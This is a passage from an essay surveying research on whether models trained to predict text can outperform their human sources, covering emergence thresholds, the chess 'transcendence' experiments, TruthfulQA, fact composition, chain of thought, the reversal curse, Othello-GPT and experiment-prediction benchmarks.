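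Michaud and colleagues' measurements of individual tokens don't show what the remaining loss consists of. By far the most common loss was close to zero, and the average came mostly from tokens with a loss of about 5 to 10 bits. Some of those tokens may have required reasoning that the models couldn't do. Others were surely unpredictable, such as a name that a story mentions for the first time, and the researchers had no way to separate the two kinds. They also sorted 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently into 400 groups, according to which weights seemed to matter for each prediction. Many groups had a recognisable skill in common, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Such skills are much simpler than hard reasoning, as one would expect of a model with 19 million weights.

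The evidence that language is made up of separate skills is weak. The loss on most tokens fell gradually as the models grew, and Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. A later paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, presents a theory that allows for both possibilities, with some datasets made up of separate clusters and others dominated by one continuous structure. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but reports that the formula, though accurate about model size, usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. Models may therefore learn rare skills sooner than it predicts.

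### Test scores as the loss falls

A more direct approach is to track both the loss and the test scores of the same models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, defined emergence by loss instead of size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests at various points in training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

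On eight of the tests, which covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, scores rose as soon as the loss began to fall. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 3.2 bits per token (2.2 in the units Du and colleagues use), and then their scores rose. None of the 28 smaller models, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens, scored clearly above chance on these four tests.

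Such a threshold may just reflect how the tests are scored. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 70% of the time solves 3% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 60%, so steady improvement at single steps can look like a sudden new ability. This probably accounts for some of the jump in mathematics, but it can't explain the threshold on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold. The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, because one of the reading tests used a similar format and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues think the four tests are harder.

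These results fit Branwen's account better than nostalgebraist's, at least up to the level of school mathematics. The harder abilities appeared late, but at a loss that ordinary training could reach, well before the last small reductions. Reasoning may still account for little of the fall in loss, because a model that passes the threshold is also learning names, facts and turns of phrase, and MMLU tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

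The thresholds also depend on the training text. Du and colleagues warn that losses on different collections are not directly comparable, and cite earlier work in which a lower loss didn't always bring better performance when the training text changed. A collection full of worked proofs and computer programs has a larger share of tokens that depend on reasoning than one full of celebrity news. The illustration's figure of one in 10,000 would therefore differ between them, and developers can raise it by choosing the training text.

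## Learning from many writers: wider knowledge and cancelled errors

A model can also do better than the people it learned from without any hard reasoning, because it learns from so many of them. One cardiologist makes mistakes that other cardiologists don't, and probably knows little about tax law. A model trained on the writing of many cardiologists and tax lawyers might avoid most of their individual mistakes and answer questions in both fields.

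Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when this can happen. They use the word transcendence for the case in which a model that has only learned to imitate a group of people scores higher than the best of them. For an exact definition, suppose that k writers answer questions, that writer i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x), and that every answer earns a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let R(fᵢ) be writer i's average score on a test, and let R(f̂) be the average score of f̂, the model with the lowest possible loss on the writers' answers. Transcendence means that

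R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum is over all k writers.

Zhang and colleagues begin with a negative result, Proposition 1. They assume that every writer is equally likely to answer any given question. A model reaches the lowest loss only if its probabilities match those of the text, and here the text is an equal mixture of the writers, so

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Sampling from this mixture is like picking a writer at random for each question and answering as that writer would. The model's score is therefore the average of the writers' scores, which cannot be higher than the best of them:

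R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

If three writers score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores their average, 60%. This expresses mathematically the intuition that "you can only copy people", but the result is slightly worse than the intuition suggests, because the model matches the best writer only if all the writers are equally good.

The result holds only if the model samples at a temperature of 1 and the writers answer every question equally often. If either condition fails, the model may outperform all its writers.

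### Mistakes that cancel

Suppose 40% of the answers to a question are right and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones, at 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer has a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%, and at 0.25 it has 98%. Near zero, the model always gives the most common answer and scores 100%.

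Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the writers, although the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, not a majority. Their Proposition 2 states that a model outperforms the best writer it was trained on at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most probable answer would outperform that writer.

The most common answer may also be wrong. If half of the answers are the same mistake and 40% are right, the model still scores 40% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it nearly always gives the most common answer, so it scores about 0%.

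Training on a single writer can cancel errors if they are random. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on one person who knows the right answers, but sometimes picks an answer at random, outperforms that person at low temperature. If a person makes the same mistake consistently, only other people's answers can outweigh it. Suppose two writers each give the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time, but each favours a different wrong answer. A model trained on either writer alone scores zero at low temperature. Training on both puts 40% probability on the right answer and 30% on each wrong one, so the model scores 100% at low temperature.

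The right answer can be the most common one even if most writers know nothing about the question, as long as those writers guess at random. If one writer in ten knows the answer to a question with four options and the other nine guess, the right option gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5% of the answers, and each wrong one gets 22.5%.

A language model trained on ordinary text predicts one token at a time, so a wrong answer can win if writers begin the right answer in different ways. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, 30% of writers write "Canberra", 30% write "The capital is Canberra", and 40% write "Sydney". A model trained on these answers would begin with "Sydney" at low temperature, although 60% of the writers were right.

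Errors in numerical estimates can cancel in a different way. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists noise as one of five reasons why an imitator might do better than people, because the error of an average answer is smaller than the average error. For squared errors, the difference is exactly the variance of the answers. If three people guess that a jar of 100 beans contains 70, 90 and 140, their errors are 30, 10 and 40, but the average of their guesses is 100. A language model doesn't get this benefit automatically. If it is trained on those three guesses, its loss is lowest when it gives each a probability of a third, so it never produces 100. If thousands of people guess and their guesses cluster around 100, the most common guess may be close to the average, and a low temperature helps again by making the model favor that guess.

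### An experiment with chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess games from Lichess, a free website. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million weights: one on games between players rated up to 1000, one on games up to 1300, and one on games up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters that recorded the moves and the result, and the models learned to predict the next character. The models were given neither a board nor the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, with Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

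At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the first. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should take about 95% of the points in a long match. These two models surpassed their training players only at low temperatures, as Propositions 1 and 2 predict. The third model did not surpass the players it learned from.

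To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that the first model played at a temperature of 0.001. For each move, they also sampled 100 moves from the model at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised this chance from 37.8% to just under 40% on average, and by more than five percentage points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably until one blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common.

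They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training games. They think a player rated 1000 is something like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. To test this, they took a million games from each collection and selected the positions from which players had moved more than 100 times in total. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the moves and divided it by its highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of legal moves. The average was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500, which is consistent with their explanation.

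This comparison is weak support because it covers only three collections and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. More varied moves also don't necessarily mean that mistakes cancel. The networks themselves may have set the limit, since a model of this size that never sees the board might not get far beyond 1500 whatever games it learned from. Training one on games by much stronger players would help separate the two explanations.

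The experiment shows that a model can play better than everyone whose games it learned from. After about the fifteenth move, most positions were new to it, so it must also have learned something general about how such players choose their moves. But 1500 is only the rating Lichess gives new players before their first game, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence of "novel abstract reasoning". They attribute the improvement to the removal of errors. The model is still much weaker than Stockfish, as one would expect from titotal's argument about training on human games.

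Zhang and colleagues also tested several existing language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lowering the temperature improved the answers, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it does not show transcendence.

### Writers who keep to their own subjects

Proposition 1 assumes that a tax lawyer writes about heart attacks as often as a cardiologist does. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that a model can then outperform the writers it learned from even at a temperature of 1. The paper calls this skill selection, and calls the cancelling of errors skill denoising.

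Take two specialists who each score 0.9 on questions in their own field and 0.3 on questions in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each of them scores 0.6. If each specialist writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model's score in either field is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

The model beats both specialists because it mostly imitates the cardiologist on hearts and the lawyer on taxes. If each specialist wrote half of the text in each field, the model would score 0.6, as in Proposition 1. If each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field, the model would score 0.42, lower than either specialist.

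Theorem 2.1 in the paper generalizes the example. For two writers a and b, let r(a) and r(b) be their scores on a question, and let g(a) and g(b) be their shares of the text about it. The model's score on the question is g(a)r(a) + g(b)r(b). To beat writer a over the whole test, the model needs the average of g(b)[r(b) − r(a)] to be above zero, and to beat writer b it needs the average of g(a)[r(a) − r(b)] to be above zero. Adding the two conditions gives

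average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0.

So the writer who does better on a question must also tend to write more about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, in both fields. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee transcendence, though. If one writer scored 0.9 in both fields, the other scored 0.3 in both, and the better one wrote 80% of the text in each, the product would again be 0.36, but the model would score 0.78, well below the better writer's 0.9.

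The two effects can also work together. If the specialists' scores are their chances of answering each question correctly, 78% of the answers in the training text are right, and a model at low temperature scores 100%. Selection can also overcome a mistake that all non-specialists share, if the specialists write more than half of the text on the subject.

Abreu and colleagues tested both effects with invented facts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could have learned the answers in pretraining. Simulated writers produced paragraphs about these people and places, with each writer using a different copy of the network that contained errors. The researchers trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences about the facts in the original, error-free network.

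To test whether errors cancel, they gave each writer a set share of correct facts, chosen at random, and replaced the rest with plausible errors, such as the wrong country. With 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single writer. The explanation is the same as for the earlier example with six wrong answers. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 writers agree on the truth, while the other 80 are spread over many errors.

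In the test of selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each writer different accuracy in different areas. They also varied how strictly the writers kept to what they knew. A writer with accuracy s in an area included a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α),

where α ranged from 0.8 to 1. When α is 1, a writer who is 90% accurate in one area and 5% accurate in another writes 18 times as often about a fact in the first. When α is 0.8, the ratio is less than four. The model became more accurate as α rose, and with enough writers its accuracy was almost perfect, even though each writer knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts.

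Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that many non-specialists share, but the writers in this test made random errors, as before. The model could therefore have benefited from cancelled errors as well as from expertise. The effect of α is good evidence that it matters who writes about what, but this experiment doesn't test how well selection works against a common misconception.

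Two years earlier, Cunningham had described selection as specialization. In his account, a model that predicts the usual answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. Similarly, a model trained on children's scans labelled by a paediatric radiologist and animals' scans labelled by a veterinary radiologist could outperform either radiologist across both sets of scans.

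In Cunningham's mathematical model, people observe the answers to some questions and use them to estimate the answers to others, and a computer then learns from what they write down. If two people record only what they have observed, the computer does better than either of them. If they also write down guesses about the rest, he conjectures that the computer learns the average of their beliefs, which makes it worse than each person on the questions whose answers that person observed. For example, if a local resident knows that a hill is 400 metres high and a stranger guesses 600, a computer that gives them equal weight answers 500.

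Cunningham concludes that language models work as well as they do only because people mostly write about what they know. He names conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as an astrologer would. He warns that post-training could weaken the selection of writers by knowledge, because imitating answers by paid non-experts may make a model worse at using expert knowledge.

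Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance, in which a computer's error is lower than the average error of individual people, the error of their averaged answer, the error of the best person overall, or the error of whoever is best on each question. Either the second or the third can be the harder to reach, because a group's averaged answer may be better or worse than its best member's. He thinks an imitator can easily reach the first three through cancelled errors and combined expertise. In the example of the two specialists, a model that scores 0.78 beats each of them overall but misses the fourth grade, because the right specialist scores 0.9 in each field. He thinks the fourth requires something more, such as answers that no single writer could give.

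### How much more a model has read

Selection can draw on a very large amount of training text. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers train models such as Meta's Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, 150,000 times as much. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 114,000 years to read that much text. If the Llama 3 figure counts tokens rather than words, the ratio is still around 100,000. A model can also memorize some passages after seeing them only a few times.

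The knowledge test MMLU provides an early measurement of the result. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that people without special training, recruited through the job website Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on the real exam where possible (about 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and "an educated guess" elsewhere. Because the estimate combines top candidates from many exams, no individual expert would be likely to reach it across all 57 subjects.

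The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% after seeing five sample questions from each subject. GPT-3 was a base model, so pretraining alone was enough for it to outscore the online workers, though it scored far below the experts. Hendrycks and colleagues found it below expert level in all 57 subjects, with scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. The comparison with people is rough because Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of the population and may not have tried very hard.

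The result reflected GPT-3's breadth of knowledge and didn't extend to reasoning. Nine of its ten worst subjects were in science and mathematics and involved a lot of calculation. It could complete a sentence explaining the order of operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues speculate that GPT-3 learned facts more easily than procedures.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides evidence that later models also got their knowledge largely from pretraining. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of school, university and professional exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% as a base model and 74.0% after post-training, so the averages give no sign that it needed post-training to acquire the knowledge these exams test. Some individual scores changed more, in both directions. Its score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test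 for graduate schools, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while its score on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance test, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

### Mistakes that most writers share

Wide reading doesn't help where most writers make the same mistake. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely to appear in the training text. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. A small version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", a larger one answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

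The models answered at a temperature of zero, where independent errors cancel. GPT-3, the best of them, was truthful on 58% of the questions with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. For comparison, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and was truthful on 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model with one-sixtieth as many weights.

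Two features of the test exaggerate the problem. Lin and colleagues developed more than half of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so 58% doesn't measure how often a model repeats misconceptions in ordinary use. They also counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a small model could score well by saying little. But larger models also did worse than smaller ones on a multiple-choice version, where no model could avoid the question.

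To check whether the wording had confused the larger models, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better on these questions. This fits the idea that low temperature favours the most common answer. A larger model learns more accurately what people write, and if most people who write about broken mirrors mention bad luck, the model does too. Selection does little to prevent this error, since physicists seldom write about broken mirrors.

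Lin and colleagues expected that simply making models larger would do little to improve their scores. Later results partly contradict this. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an early 2025 report by the test's creators, found that the most capable models now often scored highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two options per question. Recent base models also seem to improve with size, though the report leaves open whether this holds when models write their own answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, and the report attributes much of the difference to post-training.

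Post-training doesn't always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers by people's preferences. The tested models' accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly during the preliminary stage, in which they imitated chosen answers.

The scores themselves are open to doubt. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a simple set of rules could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was likely to be right. In response, the creators made the two-option version. Models scored about as well or better on it, which suggests that they hadn't relied on this trick. Leaked questions may be a bigger problem. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval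 Systems* (2026) notes evidence of contamination.

Some of the improvement in larger base models could come from a leak, because the test and its answers have been online since 2021. These models may also have become better at selecting which kind of source to follow. The web contains many pages that debunk popular myths, and a question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is more typical of those pages than of casual conversation. A model that has learned this pattern would give the debunker's answer, even if most people who mention the subject believe the myth.

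## Combining facts and inferring causes that no text states

Selecting the right specialist only helps if some specialist knows the answer. Suppose one writer knows who wrote a film's screenplay, another knows which award that screenwriter won, and nobody knows both. A model that can name the award won by the film's screenwriter can answer a question that no writer in its training data could. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization", and it goes beyond cancelling errors and selecting experts.

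### Why a rule can be shorter than a list

A model can save space by combining facts. If 200 people were born in a city, and the model learns 10 facts about the city, such as the names of its mayor and its river, then pairing each birth with each of those facts gives 200 × 10, or 2,000, two-step facts. One of them is the name of the mayor of a given person's birthplace. A model could memorize all 2,000, or it could store the 210 one-step facts and a rule for using the result of one lookup to make another.

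Abreu and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let F be the number of one-step facts, D the number of different two-step facts in the training text, and c the cost of the rule, in units of one stored fact. A list of the two-step facts takes up D units, while the rule and the facts it needs take up at most F + c. The rule is therefore shorter if

D > F + c.

The list and the rule reproduce the training text equally well, so they have the same loss on it. Only the rule works on two-step facts that the text leaves out. The argument therefore depends on a further assumption, that training tends to find the shorter of two solutions with the same loss. It also requires the text to contain many two-step facts for which one writer knew both steps, because chaining lowers the loss only where some writer has already connected the facts.

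### An experiment with two-step questions

Abreu and colleagues tested this on their network of invented facts, which has about 25,000 people, places and other entities and 54,500 one-step facts. This time each simulated writer knew a single area of the network and made no mistakes. The researchers trained a billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of one-step facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts for which one writer knew both halves. Storing the one-step facts and a rule for combining them takes less space than storing all 80,000 two-step facts, unless the rule itself takes up as much space as 25,500 facts.

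The test had about 65,000 two-step questions, each requiring two facts that came from different writers. The model answered 34% correctly. Always giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common award, would have scored 20%. The model knew the individual facts almost perfectly, so it had trouble combining them. If it gave the most common answer whenever it failed to combine two facts, it combined them on only 17.5% of the questions.

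Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step training examples, but writers who each know one area can supply only a limited number. Rewording the one-step facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. Chain of thought helped much more, and the model got over 60% of the questions right when it learned to name the middle entity before the answer (the screenwriter, then the award). Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces the problem to selecting experts, because each half is a question that some writer could have answered. Part of the difficulty remains, though, since a model that recalled both halves as reliably as it completed one-step sentences would score close to 100%.

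Larger models may not do much better than smaller ones without written steps. Abreu and colleagues saw little benefit from size in preliminary runs. They also cite earlier work on ordinary language models, which found that as models grow, the share of compound questions they get wrong despite answering each part correctly doesn't shrink.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A chain of thought gives a model no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why it should help. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that it helps because people usually write about a few closely related things at a time. An encyclopaedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model trained on such pages can predict each step well, but it has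 seen little text that directly links France to its capital's climate.

In terms of probabilities, suppose that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) P(B|A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. For example, suppose that 90% of people with a certain gene variant lack a protein, and that a disease affects 90% of people who lack the protein and 10% of everyone else. If the variant matters only through the protein, the disease affects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of people with the variant. Geneticists may have published the first figure and physicians the others, without anyone mentioning the variant and the disease together. A model asked directly might then give the overall rate of the disease, say 20%. If it first writes down whether the person lacks the protein and then predicts the disease, its predictions average 82% over many attempts.

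Prystawski and colleagues prove a theorem about a chain of variables in which the training text shows only neighbours together. The model they analyse makes an even guess about any pair it has never seen together, and going through the variables in between always brings its estimate closer to the truth. The proof adds a term to the loss that pulls every prediction towards an even guess. Real networks behaved slightly differently, tending to fall back on the overall rate.

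To test the idea, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with random connections between them. Each training sample listed only variables that lay close together. The researchers kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from ever appearing in the same sample, then had the models predict one member of each pair from the other. The models predicted poorly when they answered directly. Their predictions were much closer to the true probabilities when they first wrote out values for other variables, without being told which ones to use. These predictions were about as accurate as when the researchers chose the ideal variables for them. Writing out values for irrelevant variables didn't help.

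Written steps made almost no difference when each training sample contained nearly all the variables. They also failed when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the networks had no reliable single steps to chain together. Direct prediction was already almost perfect for pairs of variables that had often appeared together. Written steps therefore help only when the training text covers each link in a chain but not the whole chain. In that case the benefit was large. A network without written steps needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy, even though its samples were nearly complete and included the tested pairs.

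Much specialist writing plausibly meets this condition, since geneticists and physicians publish in their own journals. But these artificial worlds are far simpler than medicine. The networks chose from 100 named variables, whereas someone working on a proof or a diagnosis may need an abstract principle that nobody has listed. Prystawski and colleagues expect this to make useful steps much harder to choose.

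### Scattered hints and reversed facts

A model can sometimes combine facts from separate training documents without writing out its reasoning. For one task, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and it takes about three to fix the location, so no single document revealed the answer. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in its input and no chain of thought. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Others trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could define the function f and compute its inverse.

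These inferences relied on knowledge the models already had. The model had learned where Paris is during pretraining, so it only had to recognize a familiar city. The extra training text also contained little besides the hints, while on the web such hints would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. Even under these favourable conditions, the models made such inferences unreliably, especially the smaller ones.

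Models often fail at a far simpler inference. In *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, including one that named Daphne Barrington as the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Anyone who understood that sentence could say who directed the film. But as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, a model that had only seen the name before the description was no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

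The loss helps explain this. Predicting the film after the name is a different task from predicting the name after the film, and training rewarded only the first. This is a problem for the argument from compression, because storing a fact once and reading it in both directions would take less space than storing it twice, but training didn't find that solution.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute it to the rarity of most names and facts, which means that even the whole internet may not state a fact in both directions. They found that training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improves performance on reversed facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with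 GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. On one reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The failure therefore seems to come from always predicting left to right rather than from learning from text as such.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure how well current models infer hidden facts or reverse known ones. A model that reasons in writing could get around the reversal curse by listing film directors and checking what it knows about each, but only if its list included the right name.

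### A board that the text never shows

Sutskever claims that a network learns the process behind a text. This goes further than combining stated facts, because that process may not be described in any text. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested a simple case with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. The researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and it received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

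Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, although there are far too many possible games to memorize. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so predicting legal moves requires some way of tracking the colour on each square. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes recovered the board. When the researchers changed the activity to match a different board, the network's predictions changed accordingly, which suggests that it was using this information.

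*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the representation was simpler than first thought. The network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) then trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that different models had learned similar features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network or one kind of probe.

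It is less clear how far the finding extends to ordinary text, because in Othello, tracking the board lowers a model's loss at almost every token. In the games used to train Othello-GPT, a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves. A predictor that uses only which squares are empty has a loss of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, while one that uses the whole board has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Tracking the board lowers the loss on that move by 1.6 bits. In the earlier illustration, hard reasoning lowered the loss by 0.0003 bits per token, about 5,000 times less.

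An Othello board also has only 64 squares, and the list of moves determines its state exactly. A patient's illness or a country's economy has far more parts, and the text about it leaves most of them out. Even a very accurate probe can't show whether a network applies the rules of the game or combines many rules of thumb that usually give the right colour but might fail in unusual positions. Othello-GPT is good evidence that predicting text can lead a network to represent something the text never describes, but it doesn't show whether this also happens for causes that affect only an occasional sentence.

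### Predicting the results of experiments

Unpublished research can be used to test reasoning about real causes, because the answer is not yet in the training text and human experts can attempt the same task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and wrote a coherent altered version of each, with a different result. In their test, BrainBench, the test-taker has to pick the real abstract from each pair. The researchers counted a model as choosing whichever version had the lower loss.

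The 171 neuroscientists, most of them doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, were right 63.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their score rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from the fifth who rated their expertise on a question highest. The models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the neuroscientists' overall average. Base models did better than versions trained for conversation, so the advantage must come from pretraining.

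Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had seen the abstracts before. They compared how well the models predicted a passage with how much an ordinary compression program could shorten it, since a model can predict a memorized passage well even if the program can't shorten it much. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorization by this measure, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This is weak evidence, because the measure didn't clearly distinguish scientific articles that were in the models' training data from articles that weren't. They also compared abstracts from different months of 2023, since the earlier ones were more likely to have appeared online as drafts before the models were trained. The models did no better on the earlier abstracts.

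The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods too. But they don't seem to have approached the task as the neuroscientists did. People and models mostly found different pairs hard (the correlation was 0.15, against 0.75 between models). *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. Such models can hardly follow an argument from methods to results as a reader would, which suggests that success on BrainBench depends more on patterns learned from thousands of papers than on step-by-step reasoning.

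Picking out the real abstract is easier than forecasting a result. Scientists write the abstract after they know what they found, so the background they include may hint at the outcome. The person who alters an abstract may also leave traces. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used 100 pairs in which GPT-4 made the changes and reports that the gap between models and experts was smaller on these, though the models were still clearly ahead.

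Most of the advantage disappears when models have to supply the result themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, while others asked for a number or an explanation. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. The date was meant to keep the answers out of the training data, but several of the models came out more than six months later, so their training data may include some answers. Leaked answers would have raised the models' scores, so they can't explain why the scores are low.

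The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the result. On BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, but the researchers calculated that confidence from the difference in loss between the two abstracts. A model's probabilities may therefore contain information about its reliability that is missing from its stated ratings.

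Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background knowledge. Facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while background that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. The networks in Prystawski and colleagues' artificial worlds could find useful intermediate steps on their own, but in real science, finding those steps seems to be a large part of the problem.

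### Predicting the results of AI research

Several groups have tested models on AI research itself, where experiments are cheap enough to run in large numbers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for solving the same problem and asked which had worked better. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. The model picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new comparisons, each including at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off.

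Before this extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. Guessing at random each time would have scored only 25%, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Their description of the model's score as no better than guessing is therefore a little harsh. Still, although pretraining may have supplied the knowledge, prompting alone didn't bring it out, and most of the useful ability appeared only after the model had learned from past outcomes.

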